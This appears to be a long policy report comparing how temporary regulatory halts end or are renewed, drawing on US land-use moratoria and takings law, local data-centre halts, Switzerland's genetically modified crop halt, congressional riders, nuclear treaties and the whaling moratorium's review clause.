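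California's ban on facial recognition with police body cameras expired on 1 January 2023, after a bill to remove its end date failed in 2022. No statewide rule replaced it. Some cities, including San Francisco, kept their own bans, but police elsewhere could adopt the technology without meeting any state accuracy standard. The expiry probably had little effect at first, because Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, had announced in 2019 that it would voluntarily hold off on adding face-matching to its cameras.

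Opponents of genetic modification in New Zealand also lost their halt, but they still had a regulator, public hearings and controls that Parliament had just strengthened. Opponents of facial recognition in California had no other rules to rely on and had to start again. Police agencies there no longer needed permission to use the technology, so they had no reason to accept accuracy standards in exchange. An expiry date is therefore much riskier when the halt is the only rule. Drafters can check for this by deleting the halt from the text and seeing what the remaining law would allow.

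### Why American local halts carry end dates

The largest set of halts in force today is in American towns and counties, where property law strongly influences how they end. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and courts also apply this to regulations that restrict owners' use of their land too severely. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state must ordinarily pay an owner if its rule permanently removes all economic use of the land. David Lucas had bought two beach lots, and a new law then barred him from building on them. The trial court had ordered the state to pay him more than $1.2 million, so a county that froze hundreds of lots could owe far more if judges treated its halt the same way.

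The U.S. Supreme Court decided whether a temporary halt falls under that rule in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). Building around Lake Tahoe was washing nutrients into the famously clear lake, where they fed algae that clouded the water. California and Nevada told a joint agency to write environmental standards within 18 months and a land-use plan within another year. The agency missed both deadlines. Meanwhile it halted building on sensitive land, and landowners sued.

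They argued that the 32 months of the halt were a separate piece of property, and that the agency had taken all of it. The court rejected this by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that a piece of land extends over time as well as space, so judges must consider its whole future. A temporary prohibition cannot make land worthless, because the land will recover its value as soon as the prohibition ends. If every delay counted as a total loss, an ordinary wait for a building permit would too. The majority also feared that officials who had to pay for time spent planning would rush their plans or give up halts.

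Judges therefore assess temporary halts under a looser test, which the court had set out in 1978 in the *Penn Central* case. They weigh the rule's economic effect, how far it upsets the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor, and the character of the government's action. They also consider how long the halt lasts. The majority suggested special scepticism towards halts of more than a year, but it refused to set a limit because the trial court had found that 32 months was a reasonable time for this plan.

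The Tahoe halts were poor examples of halts with an end date. The first was to last until the agency adopted its plan, so its end depended on the agency's own work. The second was to last 90 days, and the agency renewed it. The trial judge refused to regard either as truly temporary because neither had a fixed end date. On the day the agency finally adopted its plan, California sued to block it as too weak, and a court order kept owners from building until 1987. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, counted the whole period as almost six years and noted that the "permanent" ban in the *Lucas* case had lasted less than two.

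His objection has some force. If calling a halt "temporary" protects a government from paying, officials have a reason to use the word for halts they intend to keep. A local government can answer that suspicion most easily by setting an end date. The date supports the argument that the land will recover its value, and a term of a year or less avoids the majority's special scepticism. The decision does not require a date, and the Tahoe halts survived without one, but a county attorney who wants to avoid a lawsuit will recommend one.

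State law also limits how long some halts can last. The majority left general time limits to state legislatures and listed several states that already had them, from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan. According to *Constitutional limits on moratoria* (Doering, 2026), Colorado's highest court compared a five-year halt in Fort Collins with an earlier ten-month one and held that five years was not a true "temporary time-out".

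Courts also look at what officials did during a halt. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) cites a 1976 Minnesota decision under which a halt is valid only if officials act in good faith, study the problem promptly and then adopt rules without delay. California requires a written progress report ten days before a local halt expires. North Carolina forbids an extension unless officials have taken every reasonable step to finish their work.

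Much of this pressure applies only to land. The majority in *Lucas* remarked that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if they hold it to sell. A company that cannot market a new product would therefore have a weaker claim than a landowner who cannot build, and a legislature that halts a product has less legal reason to promise that the halt will end.

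### The data-centre halts

Data centres are buildings full of computers that need very large amounts of electricity and, often, water for cooling. Many towns whose zoning codes do not mention data centres began halting applications when developers proposed sites for artificial intelligence. An inventory by Michael Bommarito, a legal scholar, covers the period up to the end of April 2026 and lists 222 halts in 30 states on data centres, renewable energy and battery storage, of which about 207 cover data centres. Ohio had 35, Michigan 34 and Georgia 24. Of the 213 with a recorded date, 130 came from the first four months of 2026.

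Bommarito compiled the survey largely with AI. Software agents searched government websites, legislative databases and news archives in every state and collected about 4,400 documents. A language model identified 709 that concerned moratoria and extracted details from them. Bommarito kept 348 records that met a minimum confidence score, then checked names and unusual cases by hand. No second person coded a sample to measure errors, and he warns that finer details, such as how a text defines a data centre, are less reliable than names and places. The inventory also includes some halts that were only proposed, so fewer than 222 were in force.

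Among the 154 halts with a stated length in Bommarito's data, the median was 365 days, and the middle half ran from about six months to a year. He thinks many local governments choose a length close to the legal maximum. He suggests that those in states without a maximum choose a year because the Supreme Court mentioned that figure.

Only 13.5 per cent of the 348 texts end the halt on a fixed date or on the adoption of permanent rules, whichever comes first. Bommarito recommends this design, which ends the halt early if planners finish the rules before the date. Mason, Michigan, lifted a 90-day halt after less than five weeks because it had adopted a new zoning district. Fixed periods (27.6 per cent) and fixed calendar dates (12.4 per cent) are together more common. A few halts have no end date and last until the local government adopts new rules or votes to end them.

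Bommarito recorded 17 extensions among 98 halts. This probably understates how often such halts outlast their first term, since most were only a few months old and had not reached their end dates. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day halt in July 2025 and extended it twice, to June 2026, while it worked on a five-tier classification of data centres. County staff had to learn about grid capacity, water use, noise and generator fumes more or less from scratch.

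Bommarito found that halts had ended in several ways but did not count how many ended in each. Social Circle, Georgia, adopted a 90-day halt in September 2025, extended it once, and replaced it in January 2026 with a rule requiring a special permit for data centres. Coweta County, also in Georgia, turned its halt into a permanent ordinance in December 2025. Two other Georgia counties, Douglas and Troup, let 90-day halts run out, apparently without adopting new rules. Their existing zoning codes still applied, but the gaps that the halts were supposed to fill seem to have remained.

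The best record of a halt from start to finish comes from East Wenatchee, Washington, where officials worried about the electricity demand and fire risk of cryptocurrency mining. The city adopted interim controls in March 2018 and extended them that November for another year. After holding public workshops and consulting the local electricity utility, it replaced the interim controls in 2019 with permanent limits on location and noise and a requirement to confirm that the grid could supply the power. Each rule addressed a problem the city had named at the start, and nobody had to prove that mining was harmless in general.

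Some halts end before their expiry date. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), an advisory note from a law firm, describes one in Hill County, the first county in Texas to halt data centres. A developer sued for 100 million dollars, arguing that Texas counties generally lack the power to zone land. Two weeks after adopting the halt, the commissioners replaced it with a checklist for developers. The developer dropped the suit in return for 100,000 dollars in legal fees.

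WilmerHale advises its clients that the rules a government adopts during a halt may matter more to their projects than the halt itself. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than almost anywhere, wrote such rules without a halt. Virginia's courts do not let counties freeze applications, so in March 2025 the county changed its code to require a special exception for data centres in places where they had been allowed automatically. But Loudoun had decades of experience with the industry, which a rural township facing its first application lacks.

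New York has adopted the first statewide halt, which has not yet ended. In June 2026 the legislature passed a bill to stop permits for a year for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it, and on 14 July she issued an executive order with a threshold of 50 megawatts. The order suspends discretionary environmental permits for a year while a state department studies energy, water and air quality. If the order expires in July 2027 before the state has acted on the study, developers will return to the previous environmental permit process, and local governments will negotiate under whatever zoning rules they have written by then. A bill in Congress would halt new data centres nationwide until legislators pass protections against AI.

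## Halts kept in force by repeated votes

A halt with an end date can last for decades if legislators keep moving the date. Swiss voters approved a five-year halt on growing genetically modified crops in 2005, and it now runs to the end of 2030. The US Congress has barred federal funding for some kinds of embryo research one year at a time since 1996. It kept oil companies out of most coastal waters in the same way from the early 1980s until 2008. Governments have also written arms treaties that call for a later decision on whether to extend them. Each of these extensions needed someone's agreement, but the procedure often made it much easier to agree than to refuse.

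### How a renewal vote works

The simplest renewal is a bill that replaces one date with another. Switzerland's parliament extends its crop halt by amending one article of the Gene Technology Act. Both chambers must pass the change, and citizens can force a popular vote on it if they collect enough signatures. Even when the extension is part of a package of farm legislation, members consider a specific text on the halt. They can debate the halt's length, attach conditions or vote the extension down without affecting anything else.

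Renewal in the US Congress often involves much less choice. Congress funds most federal agencies through spending bills that cover one fiscal year, starting on 1 October. A rider is a provision in such a bill that does something besides provide money, usually by forbidding an agency to spend any of it on a named activity. Many riders open with "none of the funds", as a 1996 rider on firearms did, according to *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*, a report by Congress's research staff at the Congressional Research Service. The prohibition lasts only for the year the money covers.

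The next year, the committees that draft the spending bills normally start from the old text, with the rider already in it. A member who wants it removed must propose an amendment and win the vote. Each chamber then votes on the whole bill, which may fund several departments, so a member who dislikes one paragraph must accept it or vote against the whole bill. If Congress misses the October deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which temporarily extends funding on the previous year's terms, including the riders.

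A halt imposed by a rider legally expires after one year unless Congress renews it. But Congress must pass spending bills to keep much of the government open, and the drafts already include the rider, so in practice the halt continues unless somebody takes the rider out. Similarly, a British order under the negative procedure takes effect unless one House objects.

Sponsors of riders seldom present them as pauses. The three below are temporary because the bills that carry them expire, so they are better evidence of how annual renewal affects a ban that its supporters want to make permanent. The Swiss halt is closer to a true moratorium, because voters approved it for a limited time and the government used that time to commission research.

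### Switzerland's crop halt

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters accepted a popular initiative to keep farming free of genetic engineering for five years. The yes vote was 55 per cent, according to Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*, a report for the Swiss public broadcaster. The government, parliament and the large business associations had all opposed the initiative, as Marjanović (2026) notes in *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*.

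The Swiss halt barred the sale of genetically modified seeds and plants for growing, and of modified animals for producing food. Scientists could still run laboratory work and field trials. According to the Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a dispatch to parliament, the sponsors mainly wanted to let Swiss farmers market their produce as free of modified organisms and to respect the public's dislike of such food. The five years were also supposed to yield new scientific findings and good rules for protecting conventional farms. Research and rule-writing can be finished, but a marketing advantage lasts as long as customers care about it, so that purpose gave parliament no particular reason to end the halt in 2010 or in any later year.

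| Decision | New end date | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005, popular vote | 27 November 2010 | Farming free of modified organisms; time for research and rules |
| March 2010, parliament | 27 November 2013 | The research programme had not finished |
| March 2013, parliament | Late 2017 | Public opposition; a mark of quality for Swiss farming |
| June 2017, parliament | 31 December 2021 | The same two reasons |
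| March 2022, parliament | 31 December 2025 | No consensus on rules; open questions about gene editing |
| June 2025, parliament | 31 December 2030 | The new law on gene-edited plants was not ready |

In 2005 the government asked the Swiss National Science Foundation to run a national research programme (NRP 59) on the benefits and risks of releasing modified plants. *Sélection d'article sur la politique suisse* (Benteli, Rohrer and Zumofen 2025), a University of Bern chronicle of Swiss politics, records that the results were meant to inform the decision due before the halt ended in 2010. But the foundation presented the approved projects, worth nine million francs, only in May 2007, a year and a half into the five-year halt. The researchers worked until 2011, so their results could not have arrived in time.

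*GM crops banned in Switzerland until 2012* (2008), a news item reposted by GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops, reports that the Swiss government wanted a first extension of three years so that researchers could finish and officials could assess the results. Parliament agreed in March 2010. It also moved the halt from the constitution into ordinary law and reworded it as a ban on granting permits, so a grower would still need a permit if the halt lapsed, as growers did in New Zealand.

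On 28 August 2012, the researchers reported that genetically modified plants posed no particular danger to health or the environment. They also found that the plants then available offered Swiss farmers almost no benefit, although plants with better properties might, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*.

By then 121 of the lower house's 200 members had already backed a motion to extend the halt to 2017, tabled in February 2012 by Markus Ritter, a farmer and Christian Democrat member. The government was willing to accept it. According to TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians*, a newspaper survey of party leaders the day after the report appeared found even those on the right in favour of an extension. Within about a month the lower house voted for four more years, a decision the business federation economiesuisse criticised in *Weitere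 Verlängerung des Gentech-Moratoriums schadet dem Forschungs- und Wirtschaftsstandort Schweiz* (2012). The upper house followed on 12 December, by a clear margin according to *Ständerat spricht sich für die Verlängerung des Gentechmoratoriums aus* (2012), a press release from SAG, an alliance that campaigns against genetic engineering.

The research affected the 2010 extension, because parliament was waiting for the results. Any effect on the 2012 votes, held after the results were in, is hard to find. The Swiss Federal Council more or less concedes this in its *Erläuternder Bericht zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2020), an explanatory report on a later extension, which notes that parliament renewed the halt although the programme had found no specific environmental risk. Some members may have changed their minds privately, but too few did to affect the result.

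Members could accept every finding of the programme, including the lack of benefit to farmers, and still vote to extend the halt. The programme tested whether the crops were dangerous, but the farmers' union wanted to know whether growing them made ecological, agricultural and economic sense. Consumer surveys at the time found that only a quarter of customers would eat modified plants. The health conclusions were also open to dispute, because the researchers had reviewed more than 1,000 existing studies and done no health experiments of their own. Greenpeace objected that many of those studies were too short and that industry had often paid for them.

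The next renewal did more to entrench the halt. The 2013 law had instructed the government to write rules during the halt that would let modified and conventional crops coexist. The government proposed these rules and special zones for growing modified crops. In 2017 parliament rejected the proposal, extended the halt to 2021 and deleted the instruction. Swissinfo's *Parliament backs extension of GMO moratorium* (2017) reports that the upper house refused to extend the halt straight to 2025. The halt now had an end date, but the law no longer required anyone to prepare for it. The government later described the law on growing modified crops as rudimentary and full of gaps, and cited those gaps as one reason for another extension.

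By 2021 breeders could use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to make small changes without adding genes from another species. Ordinary tests often cannot distinguish these plants from conventionally bred ones. The government wanted to extend the halt by four years, arguing that it lacked the data to judge the new plants and that the European Union was still working out its own rules.

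Officials asked for comments and received 116 substantive replies, of which 80 per cent supported the extension and 11 per cent opposed it. All 25 cantons that replied were in favour. The federal ethics committee supported an extension, but the federal biosafety committee opposed it. Voters had been told sixteen years earlier that the halt would allow time for scientific work, but the science academies, the universities and the national research funder took no position on it, noting that the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

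The lower house passed the extension by 144 votes to 27, with 19 abstentions, according to GMWatch's *Switzerland extends its GMO moratorium, explicitly covering gene-edited GM plants* (2021). economiesuisse's *Neue Verfahren in der Gentechnik* reports that the upper house then split 21 to 21 on whether to exempt some gene-edited plants, and its president broke the tie in favour of the exemption. The chambers compromised by keeping those plants under the halt and ordering the government to draft risk-based rules for them by mid-2024. This is the clearest case in the Swiss record of a new development changing what parliament did, but the change came from a new breeding method and the research programme had little to do with it. Parliament passed the final act in March 2022, eleven weeks after the old end date.

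The government missed its deadline too. It waited to study the European Commission's proposal, then decided to write a separate law, which it promised for early 2026. The lower house's committee for science, education and culture therefore proposed extending the halt by two years (Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, 2024, *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums*). The committee held no public consultation because nothing in the halt would change and everyone's position was already known. The government asked for five years instead, which shows how little resistance it expected. The lower house agreed in March 2025 by 153 votes to 42, according to blue News' *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. Nobody in the upper house voted against the extension in June, Swissinfo reported.

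Renewal is easy partly because the halt hurts few people in Switzerland. The committee found no discernible effect on the economy. *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the federal biosafety committee (SECB), explains that companies may sell approved modified food and animal feed, and that one soya and three maize varieties have approval. The United States and Canada complained after the 2021 decision that the halt was protectionist, but they have no vote on its renewal.

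The 2030 date may be more contested. In April 2026 EU ministers approved rules that treat plants with minor gene edits like conventional ones, and the Swiss government wants a law that would allow some edited plants under conditions. In February 2026 opponents submitted a new initiative that would require a risk assessment before anyone plants or sells modified produce. By their own count, it had more than 133,000 signatures. If voters accepted it, a licensing rule could do much of what the halt does now.

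### The embryo riders

Since fiscal 1996, the Dickey-Wicker rider, named after members of Congress Jay Dickey and Roger Wicker, has forbidden the use of federal health money to create human embryos for research or to fund research in which embryos are destroyed. Privately funded scientists could still do this work. When Congress first passed the rider, it stopped the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, from developing guidelines on embryo research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013).

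Two years later, researchers isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue in the body. The rider did not mention them because nobody had obtained any when it was written. It was therefore unclear whether the government could fund work on cells that someone else had taken from an embryo with private money. Congress could have settled the question either way with one sentence in any spending bill, but it kept passing essentially the same wording. In March 2009 President Obama lifted his predecessor's limits on federal funding of stem-cell research, and within days he signed a spending bill that contained the rider, as BNA Medical Research Law & Policy Report's *Congressional Activity on hESC Research* points out.

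The ambiguity eventually led to a court case, and in August 2010 a federal judge relied on the rider to suspend all federal funding of embryonic stem-cell research. An appeals court lifted the order temporarily in September, and the government later won the case. Scientific American's *A 1996 Federal Budget Amendment Darkens the Future*, written while the case was open, observed that Congress passes the rider each year as part of the health spending bill and does not vote on it separately. Congress had renewed the rider fourteen times without saying how it applied to the most important new technique in the field, which is fairly strong evidence against the idea that frequent expiry forces legislators to update a law.

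The second embryo rider works through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must review any trial of a new treatment before it begins. Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, proposed it, and Congress put it into the spending bill of December 2015. It bars the FDA from spending money on applications for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification", as quoted by Wagner in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. Because a trial cannot lawfully start without the FDA's review, the rider bans clinical use of the technique, whoever pays for it, which makes it a much stronger halt than Dickey–Wicker.

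In 2019, a few months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, the House Appropriations Committee considered a draft bill that did not contain the rider. The committee restored it by voice vote on 4 June, as Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports. In a voice vote, members call out yes or no together and no clerk records names, so there is no list of who voted to keep the rider.

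The 2019 episode is evidence against the claim that riders continue only from inertia. For once the draft omitted the rider, so its supporters had to act to restore it, and they succeeded easily. The rider had real support, at least in that committee. The attempt to remove it also shows how little opportunity there is to challenge a rider, since the main fight was over one amendment in one committee on one day.

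### The offshore drilling rider

The Interior Department leases stretches of the seabed to oil and gas companies. From fiscal 1982, Congress denied it the money to offer leases in certain areas, and later added more areas. By 2008 these bans and a separate presidential order, issued in 1990 and extended to 2012 by President Clinton, covered 85 per cent of American coastal waters, according to *Congressional Moratorium on Offshore Drilling in the Outer Continental Shelf*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, which wanted them to end. Supporters of the bans feared oil spills and damage to coastal tourism.

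Congress renewed the ban for 26 years, according to Hagerty's *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (2010). Then the price of crude oil nearly doubled within a year to a record, the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that August. On 18 June President George W. Bush called for an end to the bans but said that Congress should act first. On 14 July he changed his mind and lifted the presidential order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Outer Continental Shelf*. That left the congressional ban, a rider that would expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

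Congress had not finished its regular spending bills and needed a stopgap, and the Democrats, who controlled both chambers, left the offshore drilling ban out of it. The Senate passed the bill on 27 September by 78 votes to 12, according to JURIST's *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling* (2008). The vote does not measure support for drilling, because the same bill kept the government open and paid for disaster relief. A trade journalist in Oil & Gas Journal's *Watching Government* (2008) thought the lapse went largely unnoticed, perhaps because Congress was also debating the rescue of Wall Street.

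*End of an Era*, by NRDC, an environmental group that opposed drilling, blames the end of the offshore drilling ban on high petrol prices and an expensive lobbying campaign by oil companies. The price rise is the better supported explanation, because the companies had wanted the ban gone for years, whereas the high prices were new. Higher prices gave Congress no new evidence about the risk of spills, but they did raise the cost, or at least the apparent cost, of keeping the oil in the ground, which a legislature can reasonably consider. However, new offshore fields take years to start producing, so opening them could do little for drivers in 2008. Crude had also fallen by nearly a third from its July peak by the day the ban expired.

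Congress let the ban lapse during a spike in oil prices and did not restore it when oil became cheap again that winter. Eighteen months after the lapse, in April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. The lapse did not cause the accident, because the rig was in waters that had been open to drilling all along.

Hagerty points out that other restrictions still applied in some areas of the coast after the lapse, and a 2006 statute kept part of the eastern Gulf closed until June 2022. Because that statute set an end date many years away, opponents could not end the closure by leaving a paragraph out of a spending bill. They would have had to pass a repeal.

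### Two nuclear treaties

A failed renewal is harder to fix when the halt is a treaty, because the parties cannot simply pass another law the following month. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and commits the states that have them to negotiate disarmament. Italy and West Germany, among others, did not want to give up the weapons permanently under an untried treaty. The drafters therefore set an initial term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. A majority of the parties could decide for all of them.

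The conference on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in New York in April and May 1995. The article under which it met did not offer the option of ending the treaty or specify what would happen if no majority formed. The United States and its allies pressed for indefinite extension. Some non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year terms, which would have let them threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. Canada gathered more than a hundred sponsors, well over half the parties, for an indefinite extension, and the conference adopted it without a vote.

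The nuclear powers had to make concessions in return, so the same package included stronger reviews every five years, a promise to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force, and the zone does not exist. By agreeing, the states that wanted disarmament gave up their one chance to withhold consent, and afterwards they had only the reviews. The 1995 decision is therefore an unusually clear example of hardening by open agreement, in exchange for concessions.

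New START, between the United States and Russia, was shorter-lived. It took effect on 5 February 2011 and was to last ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

During 2020 the Trump administration asked for conditions on extending New START, including a broader cap on warheads and, at first, China's participation, and the United States and Russia did not reach an agreement. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire, and accepted the full five-year extension without conditions. The American position changed with the president, although the treaty's effect on American security had not changed in those weeks.

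Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year. President Trump first called this a good idea, then told the *New York Times* in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires." The treaty ended on 5 February, leaving US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons without treaty limits for the first time since 1972. That day, Trump called the treaty badly negotiated and asked for a new one (DW, 2026). When the Federation of American Scientists published *The Aftermath*, negotiators had discussed observing the limits informally, but neither president had approved this.

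When New START expired in 2026, the parties had no extension left to accept or refuse. The Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) describes the 2021 extension as a one-time option, which the parties had already used. Keeping the limits would have required a new agreement or voluntary promises from both sides. Allowing only one extension makes a treaty's second deadline much harder to survive than its first. Some other treaties avoid this problem by continuing automatically unless a party objects.

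### What decided the outcomes

New evidence had little influence on these votes. It mattered most in Switzerland in 2010, when parliament extended the halt because the evidence was not yet available. Once it was available, members renewed the halt for other reasons. In the embryo cases, Congress had not asked anyone to report before the rider came up for a vote, so members had no new findings to consider.

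The procedure for riders encourages renewal out of habit, but the 2019 vote on embryo editing and majorities of more than three to one in the Swiss lower house suggest that most legislators also wanted these halts or saw nothing to gain by opposing them. The people who lost out were few, or were foreign exporters, or were patients who might benefit from a treatment that did not exist yet. The drilling ban was different once petrol became expensive, because millions of voters believed the ban was costing them money.

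The cause of the two lapses is harder to see than what they have in common, which is that renewal needed the consent of an American president who was content for the limits to end. Bush could have vetoed a spending bill that contained the drilling ban, and Trump could let New START lapse by not answering Putin's offer. The Swiss halt has no comparable weak point, because the government cannot veto an act of parliament. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of treaty exit terms, adds that a fixed end date gives interested parties a moment to concentrate their pressure, which fits the oil companies' campaign of 2008.

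The length of the drilling ban also gives some indication of how much opponents gain from an annual expiry date. If the chance of renewal had been 90 per cent each year, the chance of 25 renewals in a row would have been about 7 per cent. At 96 per cent a year, it would have been about 36 per cent. Gersen's arithmetic assumes that a permanent law costs its opponents 10 and that each later year counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A one-year law with a 96 per cent chance of renewal then costs them about 7.4. On those assumptions, an oil company in 1982 would have been right to treat a one-year ban as close to permanent.

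That estimate is biased towards survival, because people remember and write about riders that lasted. Many others must have dropped out after a year or two with little notice, and nobody in this literature has counted them. The same bias affects all six halts and treaties, which are well documented because they lasted long or ended dramatically. They therefore cannot show how often renewal typically happens, though they can show that repeated renewal is possible without a fresh look at the evidence, and that a long record of renewal gives little protection when one necessary party changes its mind.

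Halts kept in force by repeated votes are poor evidence on whether a renewal vote works better than a permanent law that legislators may repeal. If the drilling ban had been permanent in 2008, it would probably have survived, because Democratic leaders could have kept a repeal bill off the floor until the price of oil fell, which it did within weeks. Because the ban was an annual rider, they had to get it past President Bush by 30 September, when petrol was still expensive and an election was five weeks away.

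## Halts with a scheduled scientific review

The offshore drilling ban ended because its opponents could target an annual vote. A scheduled review also sets a deadline, but it only requires someone to examine the evidence by then. Three well-documented halts relied on such a review. The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that regulates whaling, set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 and promised an assessment by 1990. Governments suspended the dumping of radioactive waste at sea in 1983 until experts had reported. The United States stopped funding some research on dangerous viruses in 2014 while an advisory board studied the risks. The reviewers reported in all three cases, but the whaling limits stayed at zero and the dumping suspension became a ban. Only the American research resumed, under a new approval process.

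### What a review clause has to settle

The review clause for product X required an agency to examine the evidence and report to Parliament by 31 December 2032. For the report to have any effect, drafters also need to specify the question it should answer, the standard of evidence, and what will happen depending on the answer.

"The evidence on product X" could mean evidence about whether the product causes harm Y, whether anyone needs it, or how much the halt has cost the industry. An agency could report accurately on the cost without telling Parliament anything new about the harm.

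The outcome of a review depends on how much risk the act tolerates. If researchers run 1,000 trials without a disaster, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true disaster rate is below 3 in 1,000, but they cannot rule out any rate below that. The product then passes if the act tolerates one disaster in 100 uses, but if the act tolerates only one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster. If the act sets no figure, supporters and opponents of the halt can both claim that the report proves them right.

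A scheduled review date binds only the reviewer, and it is useful only if researchers can finish their work by then. The Swiss research programme on genetically modified crops began too late to inform the decision it was meant for.

The weakest review clause only requires that Parliament receive the report. A stronger clause would also require members to vote on the halt within, say, ninety days. The strongest would end the halt after a finding favourable to the technology unless Parliament voted to keep it, so the halt's supporters would have to act. People who propose annual reviews of the thresholds in AI treaties face the same choice.

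None of the clauses in the three cases went that far.

| Clause | Question | Reviewer | Standard | Date | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling, 1982 | Effects of the halt on whale stocks | The commission, advised by scientists | "Best scientific advice" | 1990 at the latest | The commission considers new catch limits |
| Dumping, 1985 suspension | Risks at sea and on land; legal and social aspects; whether anyone can prove dumping harmless | Expert panels and the International Atomic Energy Agency | None, apart from the question about proof | None | Governments consider amending the treaty |
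| Dumping, 1993 ban | All radioactive waste except the high-level kind | The member governments | None | 2019, then every 25 years | Governments review the ban |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Risks and benefits of the research | An advisory board, with the National Academies | None; the board would propose methods | A goal of less than a year | The government adopts a policy and ends the pause |

### Commercial whaling

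By the 1960s, whaling fleets had nearly wiped out several large species while following catch limits that the International Whaling Commission had set too high. The commission keeps those limits in a Schedule attached to the 1946 whaling convention, and changing the Schedule takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to add paragraph 10(e), which needed 24 votes to pass.

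The International Whaling Commission's moratorium provision, reprinted in California Coastal Commission (2010), set commercial catch limits at zero for the 1985/86 high-seas season, the 1986 coastal season "and thereafter". The whaling commission would keep the provision under review and, by 1990 at the latest, assess the effects of the decision on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision". The zero limits had no end date, and the commission could consider a change and reject it without breaching the provision.

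Taken literally, the question also could not be answered by the deadline. A stock that grows by 3 per cent a year gains about 13 per cent in four years. The commission's scientists estimated that there were about 760,000 minke whales in the Southern Ocean in the 1980s, with a range of roughly 510,000 to 1,140,000. Surveys with that much uncertainty could not have detected four years of recovery.

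A change to the Schedule does not bind governments that object to it within a set period. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records objections to the halt in paragraph 10(e) from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. Japan withdrew its objection in stages between May 1987 and April 1988, after the United States had threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted whales under the convention's exemption for scientific research. Norway and Russia never withdrew theirs, so the halt has never bound them, and Norway resumed commercial hunting of minke whales in 1993.

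The Scientific Committee of the International Whaling Commission interpreted the comprehensive assessment broadly, as a study of how many whales there were, how fast stocks could grow, and how to set safe catch limits in future. By 1990 it had examined a handful of stocks in depth, including minke whales in the Southern Ocean and the North Atlantic, both of which were abundant. The commission kept the limits at zero, saying it still lacked a reliable method for turning population estimates into catch limits.

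That was a fair reason, because the method adopted in the 1970s required scientists to know how productive each stock was and how large it had been before whaling. They rarely knew either, and they argued over the figures every year while whaling went on. The committee's replacement, the Revised Management Procedure, needs only the record of past catches and survey estimates of current numbers, with their margins of error.

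Several teams proposed competing formulas. The committee tested them on computer models of whale populations over a hundred simulated years, using deliberately flawed data such as surveys that counted too many whales and incomplete catch records. The winning formula, chosen in 1991, allows no catch from a stock that has fallen below 54 per cent of its estimated size before whaling, and sets lower limits where the surveys are less certain. If nobody surveys a stock again within eight years, the limit starts shrinking towards zero.

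The scientists thus addressed the lack of safety assurance without waiting for complete knowledge of whales, by looking for a rule that would stay safe even if much of what they believed was wrong. They also built in a cautious default, under which a whaling nation that stopped paying for surveys would lose its catch.

After the commission met in Glasgow in July 1992, the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992) reported a compromise that kept the ban until the following April while seeming to bring whaling closer to resuming, probably starting with minke whales. But in 1993 the commission declined to adopt the completed procedure. Philip Hammond, the British biologist who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in protest, complaining that the commission had treated its scientists' unanimous advice with contempt.

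The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but refused to use it to set catches until members had also agreed on a Revised Management Scheme, which would cover matters such as inspectors and observers on ships. At the same meeting, it declared most of the Southern Ocean a sanctuary, closed to commercial whaling regardless of the state of its stocks. The sanctuary included the best-studied minke stock, so commercial catches from that stock were banned even if the procedure would have allowed them.

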